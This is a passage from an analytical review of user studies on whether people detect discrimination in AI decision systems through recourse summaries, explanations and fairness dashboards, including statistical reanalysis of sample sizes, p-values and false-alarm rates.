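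Even so, highlighting changed how errors were distributed between women and men. Without it, participants mistook 41 percent of the female professors for teachers, but only 22 percent of the male professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from about 19 points to under 10, while highlighting task-relevant words widened it. The gap shrank because participants who saw gendered words highlighted mistook fewer female professors and more male professors for teachers. They had mostly become more willing to contradict the AI about both sexes, so the smaller gap doesn't show that they had learned to spot its biased recommendations.

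An organisation could exploit this to make its model look fair. If two models give the same recommendations, the organisation can publish the explanation with the more respectable words. Recourse advice might also make a model look fair, even if nobody intends it to, because it mentions only things an applicant can reasonably work on, such as savings or debts.

### Reassurance from irrelevant details

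The task-relevant words described how one of the models worked, but Correll and colleagues tested the effect of information that reveals almost nothing about how a model decides. Their bar exam model used only race and gender, predicting that every black man would fail and everyone else would pass. All 83 participants saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. Of these, 28 saw nothing else, 27 also saw statistics on the model's accuracy, and 28 saw those statistics, charts comparing the candidate with others, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

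Every detail was true, but several were misleading. The model was right 93.7 percent of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8 percent of the time. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so a reader could see black men who had passed without realising that the model had predicted a fail for all of them. The charts covered every feature in the data, which suggested that the model used all of them.

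In the group with the least information, 12 participants mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, with only eight predictions as evidence. Some had probably noticed something about those predictions, while others may have been expressing a general suspicion of such systems. Only three people, one in each group, were even partly right about what drove the predictions, and one of them named race and family income.

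Participants also rated the model's fairness on seven-point scales. The average rating for fairness across races was 3.9 in the group with the least information and 4.8 in each of the others (p = 0.035). Ratings of its fairness across genders, its general bias and its ethics did not differ significantly between groups. If the four tests were independent and the extra details had no effect, at least one result this strong would turn up about 13 percent of the time. The evidence on behaviour is stronger, since people with the fullest display agreed with the model on 82.6 percent of the candidates, compared with 69.5 percent for the other participants (p = 0.0025).

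A counterfactual explanation that could change race would have exposed this model at once, by showing for any black man in the data that he would have passed had he been white. There would have been no recourse advice to give, because the model used only race and gender, so no change that a rejected candidate could make would have altered the prediction. A recourse summary would have had a coverage of zero, and a reader who checked which people it failed to help would have found only black men. Few real classifiers are this crude, and one that also gave some weight to grades could produce ordinary-looking advice.

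Extra detail can also make people worse at judging individual decisions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, asked 8,860 adults to imagine themselves as each of five credit applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was faulty. The researchers compared four explanations:

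- a list of all the data available to the algorithm
- a list of the features that mattered to the decision
- a combination of the two
- the same combination with the exact rule added

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident judging its decisions, but on average they judged worse. The plain list of available data led to the best judgements overall. It helped people notice, for instance, that the algorithm had ignored a relevant fact about the applicant, although it made incorrect data harder to spot.

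Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. More information may give people more to search through, or explaining the algorithm's logic may lead them to check whether the algorithm followed that logic rather than whether the logic was sound. The experiment concerned mistakes about individuals, so it provides no direct evidence about discrimination. But the second reason, if correct, would also apply to recourse. An applicant told that £15,000 more income would secure the loan can check that their income falls short by that amount, and may feel satisfied without asking whether other people face the same requirement.

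### Showing the figures for each group

Dashboards display group figures directly, so users don't have to infer discrimination from explanations. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with human resources staff to build FairAware, a dashboard for evaluating an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases related to age, gender and fluency in the language of the job.

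FairAware's home page displays the three groups that fare worst and lets users look up others. Each group has an overall fairness score, which combines four measures:

| Measure | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|
| Group balance | the group's rate of suggested vacancies with the average rate |
| Impact ratio | the group's rate with that of the best-treated group |
| Consistency | each candidate's result with those of similar candidates |
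| What-if fairness | the share of candidates whose result would change with a different protected attribute |

The last of these applies the flip test to a whole group, so the dashboard includes a counterfactual measure, though it does not include recourse costs.

Seventy people tried the dashboard, half of them human resources employees and half job seekers. After a tutorial, they chose an attribute that mattered to them and were asked which group experienced the most bias. Forty-two (60 percent) answered correctly. Fourteen gave unclear answers, usually by naming an attribute such as gender instead of a group such as women, and 14 gave wrong answers. Only four people named the wrong group, so 42 of the 46 who clearly named a group were correct. This suggests that many of the others had more trouble with the question than with the figures.

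Participants understood much less about what the figures meant. On a test of how the measures and the overall score worked, the median result was 40 percent before the tasks and 43 percent afterwards. Results on this test did not predict who would find the worst-off group. Participants who spent longer on the task were more likely to find it, though this may only be because careful people both took longer and did better. Verheyden and colleagues point out that the dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst, so users can find the right answer without understanding any of the measures.

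Participants also did not have to decide whether a bias existed, because the task presupposed one. They only had to name the disadvantaged group, which is half of a description in the sense used for the recourse studies. They did not have to explain how the bias worked. The seven GLOBE-CE readers who correctly described Black Box 1 may have had a similarly easy task.

Understanding the measures matters more when they disagree. FairAware lets users change how much each measure counts towards the overall score, which can change which group comes last. The researchers therefore had to mark answers according to each participant's settings, and two people could name different groups and both be right. Choosing sensible settings requires some understanding of the measures, but participants were poor judges of their own understanding. How well they felt they understood the dashboard correlated more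 strongly with their previous familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test results (0.26). Human resources employees did no better than job seekers.

### Do bias charts make decisions fairer?

In their parole experiment, Daish and colleagues gave participants charts summarizing the AI's simulated bias beside each recommendation, and reported fairer decisions. The charts showed the size and direction of the bias and how much each feature contributed to it. The study did not measure whether participants detected a bias.

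The study's evidence for fairer decisions is weaker than it looks. For each participant, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for black and white parole candidates and took the absolute difference. The average gap was largest when people decided alone and smallest when they had the charts. But each of the 48 participants made only 8 decisions alone, compared with 16 with the AI's recommendations and 32 with both recommendations and charts. With four candidates from each ethnic group, one extra mistake in either group produces a gap of 25 percentage points. Chance gaps like this tend to shrink as the number of decisions grows, so the average gap could have narrowed even if decisions were no fairer.

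Participants were right about 60 percent of the time in all three conditions. The last column of the table gives the average gap expected from people who were right 60 percent of the time about both ethnic groups, and so had no bias in accuracy.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| With AI recommendations | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
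| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

The reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate as chance gaps would. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Their other measures of fairness are also absolute differences between groups, so they have the same weakness. The charts may have made people's decisions fairer, but these results are not good evidence that they did.

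### Professionals who knew about the bias

People can fail to correct a discriminatory model because they don't notice the discrimination, as with the hiring managers in Kuhl and Bush's experiment, or they can know about it and follow the model anyway. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. About a third of them used a discriminatory model that the researchers had warned them about. The study measured participants' choices, not whether they could detect discrimination.

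The researchers first had 528 members of the public perform two tasks. They added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, and they decided how much to repay of a loan that had tripled in value. The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, based on each person's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Human resources staff chose whom to hire for the adding task, and bankers chose whom to lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

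Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned people using them that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate. They also displayed a grade beside each characteristic. For example, a man might see two plus signs next to his gender, and a woman two minus signs. Participants could therefore see how the model treated each characteristic without having to infer it from a pattern of decisions.

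The professionals were nevertheless just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model from discriminating. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. One likely reason is that the professionals brought their own preferences about nationality into their choices. Before they saw any applicants, German participants tended to say that they preferred Germans, and Italian participants that they preferred Italians. Participants rated gender as the least important characteristic.

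Participants also had a financial reason to follow the generic models, which were somewhat more accurate in the researchers' tests (91 percent versus 85 percent for hiring). In later interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override an AI recommendation.

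Financial incentives can affect whether people look at an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real loans of $10,000. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants became more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They did this less when the explanations were described as purely financial or the borrowers' demographic details were hidden, so they seem to have been avoiding learning about discrimination in particular.

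The AReS and GLOBE-CE studies gave every participant a summary and asked about bias. The studies could not show whether a manager whose bonus depended on the loan book would choose to open one, or change any decisions after reading it.

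## How the design of a study changes what users detect

In the main AReS study, nine of the ten people who read the summary detected a racial bias. In the hiring experiment by Kuhl and Bush, eight of 294 people detected a gender bias, although that bias decided every choice the assistant made between a man and a woman. The two studies had little in common except a biased system, so their results don't show that recourse summaries caused the difference. The AReS participants read four rules sorted by race and then answered a question about racial bias. The participants in the hiring experiment judged 60 pairs of candidates and were not asked about bias.

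The table compares six tests. The last column needs some care, because the researchers counted different things.

| Test | Did the question name the bias? | Layout | Where the protected attribute appeared | Was finding bias the task? | Detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReS, hand-built rules | yes, against a racial subgroup | by race | group headings | yes | 9 of 10 |
| GLOBE-CE study, Black Box 1 | "bias", but no group | by sex | group headings | yes | 7 of 8 with either display |
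| GLOBE-CE study, Black Box 2 | "bias", but no group | by subgroup | group labels | yes | 1 of 8 with AReS, 5 of 8 with GLOBE-CE |
| FairAware dashboard | participants chose the attribute | by group | group labels | yes | 42 of 70 named the worst-off group |
| Bar exam model, shortest display | fairness, after the cases | one person at a time | profiles | no | 12 of 28 mentioned a possible problem |
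| Hiring assistant | no | one pair at a time | photographs only | no | 8 of 294 |

Several columns change together from the top of the table to the bottom, so the table can't show which of them matters most. Finding out would require controlled comparisons, in which researchers change one design choice and keep the others fixed. Few exist, and some of the most useful come from outside research on recourse.

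### Naming the bias

Rawal and Lakkaraju asked participants whether the model was "biased against a particular racial subgroup", which identified both the attribute to look at and the kind of harm to look for. Ley and colleagues asked only about bias in the rules, without naming a group. But they had just explained recourse bias in a tutorial, and the rules for Black Box 1 appeared under the headings "male" and "female". Participants could therefore see which attribute to look at, which may be why the vaguer wording lowered detection so little.

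The closest controlled test of telling users what to look for is *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, which used image classifiers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied models that rely on an irrelevant mark, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. They warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible irrelevant marks and did not warn the others. Participants saw either one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions.

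Explanations helped people detect that a model relied on such a mark only when they had received the warning. Even then, only concept activation helped, and only for visible marks. Concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has specified. A manager who asks AReS for a summary by race must likewise suspect race before the method can display anything about it.

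Naming a bias can raise the number of "yes" answers by helping people look in the right place or by persuading them that there must be something to find. The second is a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope for and answer accordingly. A study's purpose is easy to guess when a tutorial on recourse bias comes just before a question about bias. Kuhl and Bush hid their purpose much better. When they asked participants what the study was about, only five said it was about the influence of AI on gender bias, and five more mentioned bias in general.

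The AReS study partly checks for demand effects. Participants who saw the averaged advice answered the same question, and only two of ten said "yes", so the question alone did not produce the 90 percent. But their display was confusing, and they could easily choose "hard to determine" instead. A clear summary of a fair model, with slightly different rules for each race, might lead far more people to say "yes".

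People can also notice a bias before anyone asks about it. Goyal and colleagues asked participants to write down reasons for some of their loan predictions before the study mentioned fairness. Participants who saw only the profile and prediction rarely mentioned gender, while those who also saw the chart with a bar for gender often wrote that they were trying to ignore gender. In the university version, a general warning about bias did not have this effect. Participants seldom mentioned universities after learning only the acceptance rates, but often did once they knew which colleges were women's colleges. Knowing which colleges would reveal the bias seems to have mattered more than knowing that a bias existed.

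### Sorting by group and showing the attribute

No study has given some people recourse advice sorted by group and others the same advice case by case. The AReS comparison did not test this difference, because the researchers organised both displays by race.

Comparisons between studies suggest that detecting discrimination depends heavily on whether users have to sort the decisions by group themselves. The hiring assistant chose the same gender in all 14 pairs of a man and a woman, which a table would have shown. Participants instead had to remember each recommendation and sort it by gender, while four scores, the candidates' ethnicity and their position on the screen also varied. In the six same-gender pairs, the assistant recommended the candidate with the higher total score, which would have reinforced any belief that it was judging qualifications.

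*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces and too little viewing time among the reasons people miss signs of a problem. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* provides experimental support from a different kind of task. In two online experiments, participants looked for errors, unrelated to discrimination, in information that an AI had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and how the display presented the material affected how well they found the errors.

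There is better evidence on the effect of making the protected attribute visible. Goyal et al. and Schoeffer et al. both found that people judged a model less fair when its explanation pointed to gender. Schoeffer et al. offer the clearer comparison because they kept the recommendations identical.

This gives recourse summaries an advantage over individual recourse advice, because they can show race and sex as headings. In principle, the headings could also expose discrimination through a proxy. The German credit model that never received the applicants' sex could still produce advice that is harder to follow under "women" than under "men", if the auditor knew each applicant's sex. The hand-built AReS model and Black Box 1 were not tests of this, because both used the protected attribute directly.

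### Preparation, expertise and attention

Both recourse studies gave everyone a tutorial, so neither shows how people would do without one. Ley and colleagues also excluded participants who failed a question about the tutorial. Seven of the eight remaining GLOBE-CE readers described Black Box 1 correctly. If the four excluded for failing had been kept and had all got it wrong, the figure would have been seven of 12, or 58 percent. Seven of eight is the result for people who understand recourse bias. An organisation that handed the summary to its staff might get a result closer to 58 percent.

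Expertise has helped less than one might expect. Verheyden and colleagues found no relation between human resources employees' years of experience and their success at naming the worst-off group on FairAware. About half of Adebayo and colleagues' participants had trained a machine-learning model, but the explanations did not help participants who had not been warned. General attitudes may matter more. In Goyal and colleagues' university version, people who trusted AI more at the start rated the biased model as fairer.

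Whether people are looking for bias or doing something else probably has a large effect on what they detect. The hiring managers were choosing candidates and could report a bias only in optional comments. But even among the roughly 190 people who made a substantive comment about the assistant, only eight (4 percent) detected a bias. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of this effect with recourse advice, giving everyone the same explanations and asking half of them to look for discrimination while the rest make ordinary decisions.

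### Detection and description

A yes-or-no question is an easier test than an open-ended one. Verheyden and colleagues warn that multiple-choice questions can overstate understanding, because people may guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced. In their own test, six of the nine questions were open-ended, and every multiple-choice question had at least four options and an "I don't know". Both recourse studies offered three answers, so a participant who chose at random would have reported a bias a third of the time.

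In the controlled comparison on Black Box 1, adding costs and group shares improved users' descriptions of the bias but not their detection of it. In the AReS study's logistic regression, the two displays also differed only in how many people described the bias correctly.

Asking participants to describe the bias also gives some protection against those who say "yes" to everything. The protection is weaker when the question names race and the rules are split into two racial groups, because the bias can then run in only two directions. Many people would guess that a biased bail model is harsher on defendants who are not Caucasian, and in the AReS study they would have been right. Rawal and Lakkaraju required an accurate description of the bias but do not report how detailed it had to be. A guess based on the usual pattern would have been wrong for Black Box 1, where men had the higher average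 recourse cost.

While a yes-or-no question can overstate what people noticed, strict marking of open answers can understate it. For example, some of the FairAware participants who wrote "gender" instead of "women" may have read the dashboard correctly.

### How obvious the planted bias is

The bias in the hand-built AReS model appeared in every rule. A real classifier might treat two groups alike in most situations but add a requirement for one group in a single situation, affecting a tenth of the rejected applicants. Someone reading its summary would have to find the one rule that differed and judge whether it affected enough people to matter.

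Even a strong bias can be hard to detect. The hiring assistant and the bar exam model were as consistently biased as possible, yet few people noticed the assistant's bias and nobody worked out the bar exam model's rule. Both systems showed their decisions one at a time, so the strength of a bias may matter mainly when the display shows the groups together, but this is a conjecture from very different studies. Goyal and colleagues mention an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin that varied how biased a model was, but it examined the fairness of people's decisions, not whether they detected the bias. A similar experiment with recourse summaries could show how small a gap readers can detect.

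### The missing fair model

Every model in the AReS and GLOBE-CE user studies was biased, so a participant who called every model biased without reading the rules would have had a detection rate of 100 percent. A high rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same participants would call a fair model biased.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study how people detect unfair outputs. A hit is a "yes" about a biased model, and a false alarm is a "yes" about a fair one. The theory separates people's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell the two kinds of model apart, from their general readiness to say "yes". The usual measure of sensitivity is

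$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve (50 percent becomes 0, and 84 percent becomes about 1). People who say "yes" to 90 percent of biased models and 90 percent of fair ones have a sensitivity of zero.

Suppose an auditor with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent reviews 100 models, 10 of which are biased. The auditor flags 9 of the biased models and 27 of the 90 fair ones, so only a quarter of the 36 flags are right. In the next table, the hit rate stays at 90 percent and the false-alarm rate varies.

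| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Fair models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 81 | 10% |
| 60% | 1.0 | 54 | 14% |
| 30% | 1.8 | 27 | 25% |
| 10% | 2.6 | 9 | 50% |

The 90 percent in the AReS study is compatible with every row. In the first row, the auditor does no better than picking models at random. In the last, half the flags are right, which would make the summary very useful.

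The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on how many models are biased. If 50 of the 100 were biased, the auditor with a 30 percent false-alarm rate would flag 45 of them and 15 fair ones, so three-quarters of the flags would be correct. Even if only 10 were biased, the flags could be useful for screening, because the auditor would have 36 models to examine more closely instead of 100 and would miss only one biased model. This use fits Rawal and Lakkaraju's advice to use AReS to judge whether a model needs deeper analysis.

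Measuring false alarms also helps distinguish better detection from a demand effect, in which naming a bias makes auditors readier to say "yes". An auditor with the same sensitivity of 1.8 but no preference for either answer would have a hit rate of about 82 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 18 percent. If a leading question made the auditor readier to say "yes", hits could rise to 90 percent and false alarms to 30 percent. In a study with only biased models, this would look like an improvement, even though the auditor had become no better at telling biased models from unbiased ones.

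Dodge and colleagues came closest to including a fair model, because half of their participants judged a classifier that had been adjusted to reduce racial bias. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate (67.1 percent for the original and 67.6 percent for the adjusted), so accuracy is unlikely to explain why participants rated the original less fair. But participants rated fairness on a scale rather than saying whether the classifier was biased, so the study has no false-alarm rate.

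An explanation can also cause a false alarm even when people read it carefully. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations for image models that relied on an irrelevant mark with explanations for models that did not. They found that methods that highlight the influential parts of an image could wrongly indicate that a model relied on the mark. Similarly, a recourse summary can show a gap between groups that doesn't exist if its search finds advice that asks one group for larger changes than necessary. A good test would therefore include summaries that AReS or GLOBE-CE produced for fair classifiers, as well as perfect summaries written by hand.

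Researchers would first have to decide what counts as fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example from Langer and colleagues in which a system selects 30 percent of female candidates and 40 percent of male candidates. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is numerical evidence of unfairness, but the people overseeing the system may still have to judge whether it is unfair. Calling this system biased is a hit under the 80 percent rule but a false alarm under a standard that allows a gap of 10 percentage points. In a recourse study, the fair model could require one group to have a job and the other to own property, at equal recourse cost. Participants who called it biased because the rules differed would raise a false alarm about recourse cost, though they might reasonably object to the different rules.

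### Auditors know what to look for

One could argue that the question in the AReS study was realistic. Auditors usually know what they are looking for, because the law defines which attributes are protected, and AReS lets them enter the one they want to check. Rawal and Lakkaraju recommend the method for testing "specific, known red-flags". For that purpose, people who know they are checking for racial bias may be better test subjects than hiring managers who haven't been told to check anything.

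This is a good defence of naming the attribute. It does not extend to a loan officer who handles cases one by one, or to a bias against a group that nobody thought to enter, such as older women when the auditor has checked only age and sex separately. Nor does it justify leaving out fair models, because an auditor who checks every protected attribute will mostly be looking at comparisons where nothing is wrong. Suppose the auditor checks a fair model for five attributes, with a 30 percent chance of a false alarm each time. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

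$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

A study could keep the AReS question exactly as it was and show half of the participants a fair model.

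## What samples of ten or twenty people can establish

The AReS study's main result is based on twenty people. Nine of the ten who read the summary detected the bias, compared with two of the ten who read the averaged advice. The GLOBE-CE study is based on sixteen people. Groups this small can show that a difference is real, but they leave its size very uncertain. Neither paper gives a significance test or an interval for these counts, so the ones below are new calculations from the published figures.

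### Could the gap be chance?

Eleven of the twenty people in the main AReS study said that the model was biased. Suppose the display made no difference, and the same eleven would have said so whichever one they had seen. Random assignment then merely dealt them into two groups. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the twenty people see the AReS summary, and in only 506 of them does that group receive nine or more of the eleven. In another 506 the imbalance is as large in the opposite direction. The probability of a gap at least this large is therefore

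$$p = \frac{2\left[\binom{11}{9}\binom{9}{1} + \binom{11}{10}\binom{9}{0}\right]}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{1012}{184756} \approx 0.0055$$

This calculation is Fisher's exact test. It suits small groups because it counts the possibilities directly, without assuming that the results follow a bell curve. Random assignment would produce such a gap in about one in 180 studies, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The test doesn't identify the cause, though, and the incorrect averages in the comparison display may have contributed more to the gap than any merit of AReS.

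The size of the gap is much less certain. An exact 95 percent interval contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. For nine out of ten, the lower end is the rate $q$ at which nine or more people in ten would detect the bias only 2.5 percent of the time:

$$10\,q^9(1-q) + q^{10} = 0.025$$

For nine out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55.5 to 99.7 percent, so AReS readers in general might detect this bias almost always or only slightly more than half the time. For two out of ten, the interval runs from 2.5 to 55.6 percent. By Newcombe's method, a standard approximation, the difference between the two displays could be anywhere from 27 to 87 percentage points.

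The two intervals overlap very slightly, even though the test finds a clear difference. These results are compatible because the displays would be equally good only if both true rates were at the extreme ends of their intervals.

An interval also assumes that the participants are a random sample of some larger group. Rawal and Lakkaraju do not describe their 21 participants, so it is unclear whether the interval of 55 to 100 percent applies to loan managers, computer science students or people who do online surveys.

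### The other comparisons

The next table shows the results of Fisher's test for every comparison in the two studies. The new method is AReS in the 2020 study and GLOBE-CE in the 2023 study, which compared it with AReS.

| Classifier | Measure | New method | Comparison | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built rules (2020) | detection | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.0055 |
| Hand-built rules (2020) | description | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.0031 |
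| Neural network (2020) | detection | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Neural network (2020) | description | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression (2020) | detection | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 1 |
| Logistic regression (2020) | description | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0.64 |
| Black Box 1 (2023) | detection | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 |
| Black Box 1 (2023) | description | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.0014 |
| Black Box 2 (2023) | detection | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.12 |
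| Black Box 2 (2023) | description | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.077 |

Rawal and Lakkaraju do not report how they grouped the 36 additional participants in the 2020 study. The last four rows for that study assume four groups of nine. If there were instead two groups of eighteen, and everyone judged both classifiers, the counts would double, both p-values for the neural network would fall to about 0.012, and the p-value for describing the logistic regression's bias would fall to 0.31. Rawal and Lakkaraju write that AReS "clearly outperformed" the averages on the neural network. That claim would be fair with groups of eighteen, but with groups of nine the difference could easily be chance.

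Three of the ten p-values are below 0.01. Running ten tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance, but these three remain significant after a standard correction for this (Holm's method). But the ten results are not fully independent, because the same sixteen people judged both of the 2023 classifiers. An unusually careful group of GLOBE-CE readers would have raised the counts for both.

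The results for Black Box 2 show how easily a study of this size can miss a real difference. If GLOBE-CE's true detection rate were five in eight and that of AReS one in eight, a new study with eight people in each group would reach p < 0.05 only about 40 percent of the time. Ley and colleagues may well be right that GLOBE-CE helped people detect this bias, but they needed about eighteen people per group for a good chance of showing it.

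### Equal scores do not show equality

With the logistic regression, 88.9 percent of people detected the bias with each display, and Rawal and Lakkaraju conclude that the two methods "performed comparably". That is true of the scores, but the true difference could be as much as 34 points in favour of either method if each group had nine people, or 23 points if each had eighteen.

Showing that two displays are nearly equal takes more people than showing that they differ greatly. If both had a true detection rate of 89 percent, a study would need about 170 people per group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a difference of more than 10 points. A p-value of 1 from nine people therefore doesn't show that averages are as good as AReS when the underlying advice is sound. The argument about LIME's linear approximation is better support for that view, since it doesn't depend on the size of the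 study.

The same caution applies to Black Box 1, where seven of eight people detected the bias with either display. Because almost everyone answered "yes", neither display could have done much better than the other, also limiting the comparison.

### Small studies exaggerate the effects they find

With ten people per group, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the groups differ by at least five people. Any significant result will therefore show a gap of at least 50 percentage points, whatever the true gap is. With eight per group, the minimum is again five people, or 62.5 percentage points.

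Suppose that 80 percent of people would detect a bias with one display and 40 percent with another. A study with ten people per group would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time, and the gap in those significant results would average about 65 points instead of the true 40. If researchers mostly publish significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated gaps and seldom learn of the studies that found no significant difference.

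The 70-point gap in the AReS study may still be accurate. If the true rates were 90 and 20 percent, a study with ten people per group would detect the difference 84 percent of the time. But a reader who knows only that a small study reported a striking gap should expect a larger study to find a smaller one.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found a related pattern in a meta-analysis of 27 articles, where studies with a higher risk of bias in their methods reported larger gains from explanations. Across the 7,706 participants who could be compared with people getting AI advice alone, explanations added only a small gain. Haag examined performance on classification tasks, not detection of discrimination, and the pattern concerned the quality of the methods rather than the number of participants. The pattern is still a reason to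 be wary of large gains from loosely reported studies.

### How many people a finer comparison needs

Comparing AReS with an accurate alternative, such as the average number of changes for each race, would need more people. Many readers would presumably detect the bias with the alternative too, so the difference would be smaller and harder to find.

Suppose the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with an average of $\bar p$. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

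$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. Fisher's test requires somewhat more people than the formula gives because it is more conservative.

| True detection rates | People per group, usual formula | People per group, Fisher's test |
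|---|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | 7 | 10 |
| 90% and 50% | 20 | 25 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 | 72 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 | 219 |

Halving the difference between groups that a study is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs. With ten people per group, a study would have only about a 6 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 90 percent and 70 percent.

Some recent experiments on explanations have used calculations of this kind to choose their sample sizes. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tested a conversational guide to explanations, called for 53 people in each of six groups, or 318 in total. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, called for 179 people in four groups. Both assumed a "medium" effect, which for two groups is about the difference between 90 and 70 percent.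 That size is a statistical convention, and neither study based it on evidence about how large a difference would matter in practice. Both planned groups at least four times as large as the ten people in the main AReS study or the eight in the GLOBE-CE study.

### Exclusions

Ley and colleagues dropped 8 of their 24 participants and analysed the other 16. *Explanation Navigator* lost 4 of 320 people to attention checks, and the policing study lost 29 of 209.

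Random assignment is meant to make the groups alike, and dropping participants afterward can undo this. If one display confuses more people and the researchers remove them, that display will look better than it is. Here three people failed the question in one group and four in the other, so there is little sign of such an imbalance.

The GLOBE-CE result for Black Box 1 also holds even if we put all eight excluded people back and assume that none of them could have described the bias. The comparison is then seven of twelve GLOBE-CE readers against none of twelve AReS readers, with a p-value of about 0.005. The difference could disappear if we assumed instead that the excluded AReS readers had all been right, but that is far-fetched because none of the eight remaining AReS readers was right.

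Excluding one more AReS reader to even up the groups is harder to defend. Fisher's test works equally well with groups of eight and nine, and Ley and colleagues do not explain how they chose whom to remove. For Black Box 2, restoring that person lowers the p-value from 0.12 to just under 0.05 if they did not detect the bias, and raises it to 0.15 if they did. A significance threshold means little with so few participants, since one person's answer would decide whether the study had a conventionally significant result.

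The AReS study excluded only one response, because the two evaluators disagreed about the participant's description. Only people who answered "yes" had to write a description, so this participant had presumably detected the bias. The p-value for detection stays below 0.01 if they are included, whichever group they were in.

### Who marks the descriptions

When participants describe the bias in their own words instead of answering yes or no, someone has to judge whether each description is correct. Researchers usually have two people mark the answers separately and report how well they agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

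In the main AReS study, the evaluators probably marked twelve descriptions and agreed on eleven. That would be a kappa of about 0.82, which is good, but twelve answers are too few to estimate kappa well. Rawal and Lakkaraju do not say whether the evaluators knew which display each participant had seen. An evaluator who knew, and who expected AReS to work, might have marked a vague answer from an AReS user more generously. Ley and colleagues do not say who marked the answers in their study.

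For Black Box 1, the marking rule could matter more than the number of participants. If a more generous marker had accepted three of the AReS readers' answers, for instance because they correctly named the savings requirement, the p-value would have risen from 0.0014 to 0.12. Publishing the anonymized answers would let others apply a different rule.

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) is an example of more careful practice. Peters and Carman classified 220 papers on user studies and reported agreement with each other (kappa) between 0.71 and 0.90 for every category. For the category that required the most judgement, they also had two outsiders apply the same criteria to a quarter of the papers. The outsiders' agreement with them was somewhat lower, at 0.66 and 0.74, which suggests that agreement between two close collaborators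 can slightly overstate how reliable a classification is.

### One planted bias in one model

A larger sample would narrow the intervals, but only for the classifier that people had seen. If a thousand people read the four hand-built bail rules, researchers would know precisely what share of people detect that bias in those rules. They would learn very little about how well people detect bias in a summary with fifteen rules, or a bias against older women in a lending model. A larger sample also wouldn't provide a false-alarm rate, because measuring one requires showing people a fair model.

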